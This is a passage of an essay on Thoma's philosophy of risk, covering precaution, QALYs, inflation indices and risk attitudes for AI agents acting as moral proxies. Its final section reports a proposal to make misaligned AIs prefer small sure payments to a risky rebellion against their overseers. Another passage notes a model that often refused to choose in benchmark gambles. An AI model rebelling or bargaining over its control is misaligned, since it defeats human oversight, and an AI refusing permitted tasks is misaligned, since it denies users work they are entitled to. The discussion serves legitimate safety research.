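The same problem affects rules that governments impose on themselves. Precautionary principles require governments to stop or limit an activity, or take protective measures, once a possible harm is serious enough and likely enough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for such principles is that governments have often ignored early warnings and let avoidable damage happen. In "Time for Caution" (2021), Thoma asks whether the principles protect against such delay.

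Suppose a government will not accept a 1% chance of poisoning a region's drinking water. A company applies to drill a well that has a 0.1% chance of doing so, and the government approves it because the risk is far below the threshold. It then approves more wells with the same risk for the same reason. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n wells poisons the water is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is just under 1% for ten wells and about 1.09% for eleven. For a hundred wells it is about 9.5%, more than nine times the risk the government meant to rule out, even though each well was below the threshold when considered alone.

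Thoma concludes that a precautionary principle has to apply to a course of action over time, but this creates new opportunities for delay. The threshold for too much risk is usually vague, so one more well never seems to cross it. People also tend to ignore past risks. Suppose a well can poison the water only during drilling, and the first ten caused no harm. The government may reason that the next ten carry a risk of just under 1%, as the first ten did, and leave out the risk it has already taken. If it reasons this way for each set of ten, it will drill all hundred wells.

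A defender of precaution could answer that this calls for better administration. A regulator could publish an exact limit on total risk for each decade, subtract each permit's risk from it, and not reset the count early. That would remove the vagueness, and it seems practical where one agency issues all the permits and can estimate the risks. It would work less well for harms with many sources or unknown probabilities, where people most often invoke precaution. The agency would also have to refuse a well in the ninth year that it would have approved in the first, even though the well is no more dangerous.

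### Cautious patients

Health economists usually add up the benefits of very different treatments in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in perfect health counts as one QALY, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. To find the fraction, researchers often ask people how many years in perfect health they would consider as good as a longer period of illness. If someone considers six years in perfect health as good as ten years with a condition, they give each year with that condition a weight of 0.6. The weights come from people's own valuations, although economists normally average them over the population.

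In *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, Thoma (2025) points out that economists stop deferring to people's preferences when a treatment has uncertain results. They then compare treatments by expected QALYs, which treats every patient as neutral about risk. In Thoma's example, one treatment certainly brings 2 QALYs, while another has a 50% chance of bringing 5 and otherwise brings nothing. The second has an expected gain of 2.5 QALYs, so the standard method recommends it if the costs are equal, even if every patient is risk-averse enough to prefer the first.

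She also cites a 1997 study of treatments for an enlarged prostate. Immediate surgery gave an otherwise healthy 70-year-old man more expected QALYs than watchful waiting. When the researchers assumed mild to moderate risk aversion, waiting was better, because the immediate dangers of surgery then counted for more.

Many health economists think that such risks don't matter to a government, because they cancel out over a large population. If 10,000 patients receive the sure treatment, they gain 20,000 QALYs in total. If they receive the gamble, they can expect to gain 25,000, and would gain less than 20,000 only if fewer than 4,000 of them benefited, which is virtually impossible. Thoma replies that about 5,000 patients would still get nothing, and each of the 10,000 faced an even chance of being among them. Health is mainly valuable to the people who have it, and in her view a government that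 looks only at the total treats people as mere vessels for health. She notes that her own long-run argument against Buchak doesn't help the economists either, because few patients face life-changing treatments often enough for their luck to even out.

Her reply is convincing when the treatments cost the same and all the patients agree, since nobody then gains from overruling them. It is less convincing when the safer treatment costs more and the budget is fixed, because the extra money comes out of other patients' care, and they may lose years of healthy life so that someone else can avoid a gamble. Glynn and Lomas, in *How Uncertainty Matters Under Risk Neutrality*, describe the usual starting point as the assumption that "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY". This assumption is appealing partly because it counts a year of health equally, whoever gains it. Thoma's argument shows that patients' caution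 should be given some weight, but doesn't establish how much weight it should have relative to other patients' health.

Economists have developed one remedy, generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness analysis, or GRACE, which allows for risk aversion about quality of life. Healthcare Economist's *What is the impact of implementing GRACE on health care budgets?* (2025) explains that it gives relatively more value to treatments for severe diseases and less to treatments for mild ones. GRACE requires data on how cautious people are about their health. Mulligan, Baid and colleagues collected such data from a representative sample of Americans in *Risk Preferences Over Health* (2023). Thoma welcomes the approach but notes that it is complicated, has had little uptake and doesn't account for caution about length of life. If it used the average attitude to risk, it would still override the preferences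 of patients who are bolder or more timid than average. Her simpler proposal is to tell policy-makers and the public how much risk each patient would face, and to let patients and doctors choose between treatments where this is affordable.

### Measuring inflation

Official statistics also depend on choices about whose preferences count. Thoma (2023), in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, uses the example of British inflation during the recent cost-of-living crisis. The Office for National Statistics tracks the prices of about 700 goods for its main index, the Consumer Price Index. It bases the quantities on what households buy, and each household counts in proportion to its spending, so richer households have more influence on the index.

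Suppose a country has two households. One spends £4,000 a month on goods whose prices have risen by 4%, and the other spends £1,000 on goods whose prices have risen by 10%. Weighted by spending, inflation is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%. If both households count equally, it is 7%. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on what the figure is for and how much each household should count. Choosing which goods to include also involves values. Anti-poverty campaigners complained that the basket of goods used to measure British inflation contained too few of the cheap supermarket own-brand products that the poorest households rely on. Publishing separate figures for rich and poor doesn't solve that problem if nobody has collected the prices of those products.

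Philosophers who worry about such value judgements often propose that scientists should adopt values chosen democratically. Thoma thinks this is not enough, because citizens will still disagree after the choice. Those who share the official values can support their arguments with official statistics, while those who don't have to rely on anecdotes. The second group therefore doesn't enter public debate as equals, and finds it harder to hold the government to account or to change the official values later. Research that concentrates on one measure of inflation "reflects a one-sided social reality", she told Research in Bavaria in *Philosophical view of economic issues*. She wants social scientists to work from several sets of values at once. They could publish dashboards of different indicators, or tools that let people see how changing the weights in an index affects it.

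Publishing more inflation figures could also make it harder to hold a government to account. Ministers could quote whichever rate looked best that month, and voters who saw five rates might stop trusting any of them. Some decisions also need a single number, such as a central bank's inflation target or the yearly increase in pensions. But a government can fix in advance which index it will use for pensions and still publish the others, so that pensioners can check whether the chosen index suits them. Selective quotation is a more serious problem, but ministers can already do it with a single index by choosing which months to compare. With several indices, the campaigners could at least respond with a figure of their own.

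## How much risk should artificial agents take on people's behalf?

A doctor choosing for an unconscious patient may know exactly how much the patient values each year of life and still not know which treatment to pick. If reasonable people can disagree about the gamble in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, which carries a 10% chance of losing 18 years, the doctor has to decide whose attitude to risk to apply. Thoma considers three possible answers. The first is that the doctor may apply any reasonable attitude, including her own. The second is that everyone who chooses for others must apply one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality, which means judging options by their expected value alone. The third is that the doctor should defer to the patient's attitude.

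Philosophers' intuitions conflict on this question. Lara Buchak thinks we have to defer to a patient's attitude to risk if we know it. Luc Bovens thinks a decision-maker may be more cautious than the patient would be, because the decision-maker would feel responsible if things went badly. Ordinary behaviour doesn't do much to settle the question either. Thoma cites a meta-analysis which found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with the choices they made for those others.

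Thoma thinks the answer depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose the doctor takes the gamble for a cautious patient, who is lucky and loses nothing. If the patient cared about safety for its own sake, the doctor has still deprived her of that safety. If her caution was only her way of pursuing a long life, she got everything she wanted, and it is harder to see why the doctor should have copied it. Thoma compares such caution to a shopper's habit of always taking the left-hand one of two equally good lettuces, which someone shopping for him would have no duty to copy. She allows that caution may matter more than that, perhaps as part of someone's character, but even a cautious person might be happy for her representative to take more risks.

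This seems at odds with her defence of the Cookie Monster, since she objected to economists overriding his caution even if that caution was only a choice of means. The cases differ because the Cookie Monster has made a choice and the unconscious patient hasn't. A policy-maker who picks a treatment for thousands of conscious patients is somewhere in between, and the article leaves open how far they should defer.

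Others have since taken firmer positions. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, Zhou (2026) argues that when we know a patient's attitude to risk, the only appropriate response is to defer to it, and applies this to therapeutic uses of AI. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) connected risky choices for one person with the distribution of benefits and burdens among several. For patients whose attitude nobody knows, Buchak had already recommended the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes, arguing that no reasonable person could complain of too much care. Thoma doubts that this is obvious, citing an argument that a gamble can be right for desperate people if it gives them their only chance of a minimally decent life.

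### The moral proxy problem

How much risk to take on someone's behalf is a more complicated question when a machine makes the choice. In her 2022 chapter, Thoma discusses self-driving cars, trading programs and robot nurses, which make decisions without continuous human input but can't bear moral responsibility for them. She therefore treats such a machine as a moral proxy, an artificial agent that decides on behalf of a human agent. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear which human agent that is. It could be a low-level agent, who is the individual user or the person who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a driver, or a high-level agent, such as a designer, distributor or regulator who can determine the behavior of many machines at once.

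A driver will probably face a particular kind of dangerous situation only once in her life. A manufacturer decides how every car it sells will behave in every situation of that kind, so it has reason to consider those situations together rather than one at a time.

Designers usually start with an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes by how well they meet the machine's goals. A car's formula might reward a fast journey and low fuel use and subtract a great deal for injuries. They then program or train the machine to maximize its expected score. Because the score is meant to measure value, this amounts to expected utility theory on the realist reading, which rules out pure risk aversion. The machine will therefore be risk neutral about value, even where many thoughtful people would not be. Thoma objects that designers have adopted this attitude largely without discussing it.

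### One choice and many

Thoma's main example is a computer that coordinates rescues and has one team to send to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise will save nobody. If every life counts equally, the expected number of lives saved is 1 at the first accident and 1.5 at the second, so a risk-neutral computer sends the team to the second. Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. Their choice is easier to defend if the chance of saving three people is only 34%, but a risk-neutral computer would still send the team to the second accident, because the expected number of lives saved there would be 1.02.

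Suppose a regulator has to settle a hundred such choices at once, all in the same way, and the rescues succeed or fail independently. The cautious policy saves exactly 100 people. The risky policy saves 150 on average, and saves fewer than 100 only if fewer than 34 rescues succeed. Thoma puts the chance of this below 0.5%. It is about 0.04%, the same as the chance that Samuelson's colleague would lose money on a hundred bets. She concludes that insisting on the certain rescue every time would be unreasonably cautious.

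Her other example is a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway. It is approaching a person stumbling at the roadside, while a car with two passengers comes up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both passengers. Its own passenger is safe either way. Staying means 0.003 expected deaths and changing means 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma expects many people would stay, to rule out killing two people.

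Over 100,000 independent situations of this kind, staying in lane causes 300 deaths on average and changing lanes causes 200. Thoma says the chance that staying causes fewer than 250 deaths is less than 0.1%. It should be about 0.14%, but this doesn't affect her argument. She is right that the chance that changing causes more than 250 is about 0.7%. If one fleet of cars always stayed in lane and another always changed, the chance that the second fleet would kill more people is roughly 1 in 10,000.

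A machine acting for a low-level agent, such as a driver, may therefore need to be risk averse, while one acting for a high-level agent, such as a regulator, should be risk neutral in each single choice. These attitudes are consistent because the driver and the regulator face different decisions.

The regulator needs more repetitions the smaller the risky option's average advantage is. In the version with a 34% chance of success, a hundred risky rescues would save fewer people than the cautious policy about 46% of the time. That figure would fall below 1% only after about 27,000 rescues. Thoma says only that the argument works from a "sufficiently large" perspective, and when the risky option is only slightly better, a single country's rescue service may never carry out enough rescues.

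The two levels conflict mainly over choices that are rare and serious for each user but common across all users. Thoma notes that a user who very frequently faces the same kind of risk has her own reason to be risk neutral about each instance. This is probably true of an investor whose program makes thousands of small trades.

### Arguments for each level

Thoma's main argument for having artificial agents act on behalf of their users is liberal neutrality, the idea that those in power shouldn't impose one view on matters about which reasonable people disagree. If the right level of caution is such a matter, each owner could choose a setting for her own machine. Some philosophers had already proposed adjustable ethics settings for cars, and Thoma said in her Oxford seminar that they should add one for risk. She also thinks it would be unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make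 sense only across a whole fleet. Users decide whether to switch the machine on, and they may witness the harm and have to live with the memory. They may feel responsible even if they aren't legally responsible, which is a heavy burden if the machine did something they would have refused to do.

On the other hand, designers determine thousands of outcomes. To build a cautious machine for each user, they would have to ignore the extra deaths they could predict from their own decision. Thoma also cites an argument about moral luck by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. Two people may use identical cars in the same way, and only one of the cars may ever meet a stumbling pedestrian. Blaming only the unlucky owner seems unfair, so Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would hold all users collectively responsible. Thoma adds that holding the manufacturer responsible would solve the same problem. The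 drawback of the high-level view is that companies and governments gain control over decisions that individuals used to make, and use it to impose choices that many of them would reject.

Liberal neutrality is less persuasive when the risk falls on other people. In the lane-changing case, the owner's caution moves danger from two strangers to a third and makes her own passenger no safer. Someone with an equal chance of being any of those three strangers would have a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and a 0.067% chance if it changes. However cautious she is about her own life, she should prefer the smaller chance of losing it. Similarly, someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people who depend on the rescue computer would have a 25% chance of rescue under the cautious policy and 37.5% under the risky one. The caution in these examples comes from the decision-maker's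 dread of saving nobody or killing two, and it isn't clear that strangers should bear more risk to spare her that. The case for adjustable settings is much stronger when a machine risks its user's own money or health.

Thoma argues that sharing responsibility between users and designers, as Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi propose for AI in general, doesn't settle how to build the machine. Users and designers could negotiate, but they would first have to agree whether they were negotiating about one rescue or a hundred. She also thinks sharing the blame would be unfair if designers had to answer for deaths caused by their users' caution, or users for a failed gamble that only a regulator would have taken. The charge of unfairness is a little too strong, because a buyer who knows that her car minimises expected deaths has accepted that policy to some extent. Thoma concedes in a footnote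 that users may deploy a machine knowing how it will act.

A regulator could also compromise by allowing cautious settings only where the expected loss is small. In the 34% version of the rescue case, caution saves two fewer lives per hundred rescues on average, but in the original version it saves fifty fewer. The regulator would still have to set the limit by looking at the total, so this would give users some say without giving the two levels equal weight.

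Thoma doesn't choose between the levels. "We can't do both," she wrote on an LSE blog in 2021, adding that the right answer may vary by context. She called both options undesirable in the abstract for her Oxford seminar, and told the audience she was "genuinely puzzled".

A reader of the blog post objected that the low-level view doesn't settle what the computer should do when a human coordinator could reasonably go to either accident. But a person can be free to choose either option and still want her proxy to follow the choice she makes. If the local authority that runs the rescue service prefers the certain rescue, its computer should go there. When the user's attitude is unknown, Thoma's chapter proposes either surveying people and building in the typical judgement, or following Buchak and using the most cautious reasonable attitude. The objection is stronger when users have no attitude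 to discover. Few car owners have thought about killing one person or two, and Thoma's work on vague preferences suggests that many would have to pick a setting more or less arbitrarily.

### Many copies of one model

The argument for risk neutrality relies on Thoma's explicit assumption that the rescues' outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that all hundred rescues succeed or fail together, perhaps because they depend on the same helicopter design. The risky policy then has a 50% chance of saving 300 people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The average is still 150, but repetition has removed none of the risk. The regulator faces the original choice with a hundred times as many lives at stake, and if caution was reasonable for one coordinator, it seems at least as reasonable for the regulator.

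Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. If the rescues fall into ten groups of ten, and each group succeeds or fails as a whole, the risky policy saves fewer than 100 people about 17% of the time. Lowering that figure would require more groups rather than more rescues in each group.

Thoma's examples leave out the risk that copies of one AI model may share a mistake about the probabilities and so fail together. If every copy estimates a 50% chance of success when the true chance is 30%, a hundred risky rescues save only 90 people on average, fewer than the cautious policy would. More rescues make this shortfall more certain. A human rescue service has some protection against this because different coordinators make different mistakes.

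Linked outcomes could reverse Thoma's conclusion about who should be more cautious. Suppose a million people each let a copy of the same model manage their savings and accept a 1% chance of losing everything. If the losses are independent, about 10,000 people will be ruined, which a government can plan for, but if all the copies buy the same assets, there is a 1% chance that everyone will be ruined at once. Each user's risk is the same in both cases, but in the second a regulator has good reason to be more cautious than the users.

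### Attitudes to risk in current AI agents

Thoma's chapter had in mind machines whose objectives somebody had written down. Developers now build many AI agents on language models, which acquire much of their behaviour in training. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), written with funding from OpenAI, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán considered what attitude to risk such agents should have. They used Thoma's three answers about choosing for others and distinguished two kinds of AI agent. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool exists to produce good results, so its developers should set or tightly limit its attitude to risk. On this account, an assistant that sends emails in someone's name is a proxy, and it would represent a timid person badly if it took bold risks.

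This distinction resembles Thoma's but isn't the same. Developers who set a tool's attitude to risk may still be thinking only of the individual user, like a financial adviser who steers a nervous client away from always choosing the safest investment. In Thoma's terms that is low-level framing, even though the user has no control. Her high-level agent considers what happens to everybody. Clatterbuck and colleagues also cite experiments in which 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, so risk-neutral agents would misrepresent most users.

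Many recent models do behave that way, at least in simple gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount between 5 and 15, to find the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble. GPT-4.1, from OpenAI, switched at 7.57 tokens, which is clearly risk averse. GPT-5.6 switched at 9.49, which they count as risk neutral. (A risk-neutral model that takes the sure option in a tie would switch between 9 and 10.) They found that newer models more often just calculate the expected value, and that the choices of many of them depend little on what is at stake.

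Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious, and its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the choices together or one at a time. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that building larger models does not inevitably produce risk neutrality, which supports Thoma's view that agents should be risk neutral only if somebody deliberately chooses it. However, they tested mostly hypothetical bets at even odds and warn that the results may not predict what agents do in real work.

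Developers may soon be able to make that choice more directly. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes character traits for training a model. In one version, the model is meant to regard its attitude to risk as "a setting rather than a fixed fact about me". This is close to the adjustable setting Thoma suggested, but the developer or operator chooses it instead of the individual user.

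The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want AIs to be risk averse for a different reason. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they propose training AIs to treat additional money and computing power as worth less and less, so that an AI with bad goals would prefer a small, likely payment to a risky rebellion. They suggest the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. An AI with this function would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. They would pay every running copy of a model separately, in case the copies don't care about one another's income.

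This risk aversion differs from the pure kind that Thoma defends, because it concerns resources, which are a means to whatever the AI values, and the AI still maximises expected utility. It also concerns the AI's own wealth, and would be a poor way to manage the user's. An AI with this function takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100. Because its caution doesn't change as it gets richer, it would also take a hundred sure payments of $40 over a hundred of the gambles, although the gambles would bring in less than $4,000 only about 1.8% of the time. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying the AI in a way that makes it risk neutral about the user's money, much as hedge funds design bonuses for cautious traders. They say the same method could produce any other attitude to the user's wealth, so whoever designs the payments would still have to answer Thoma's question.
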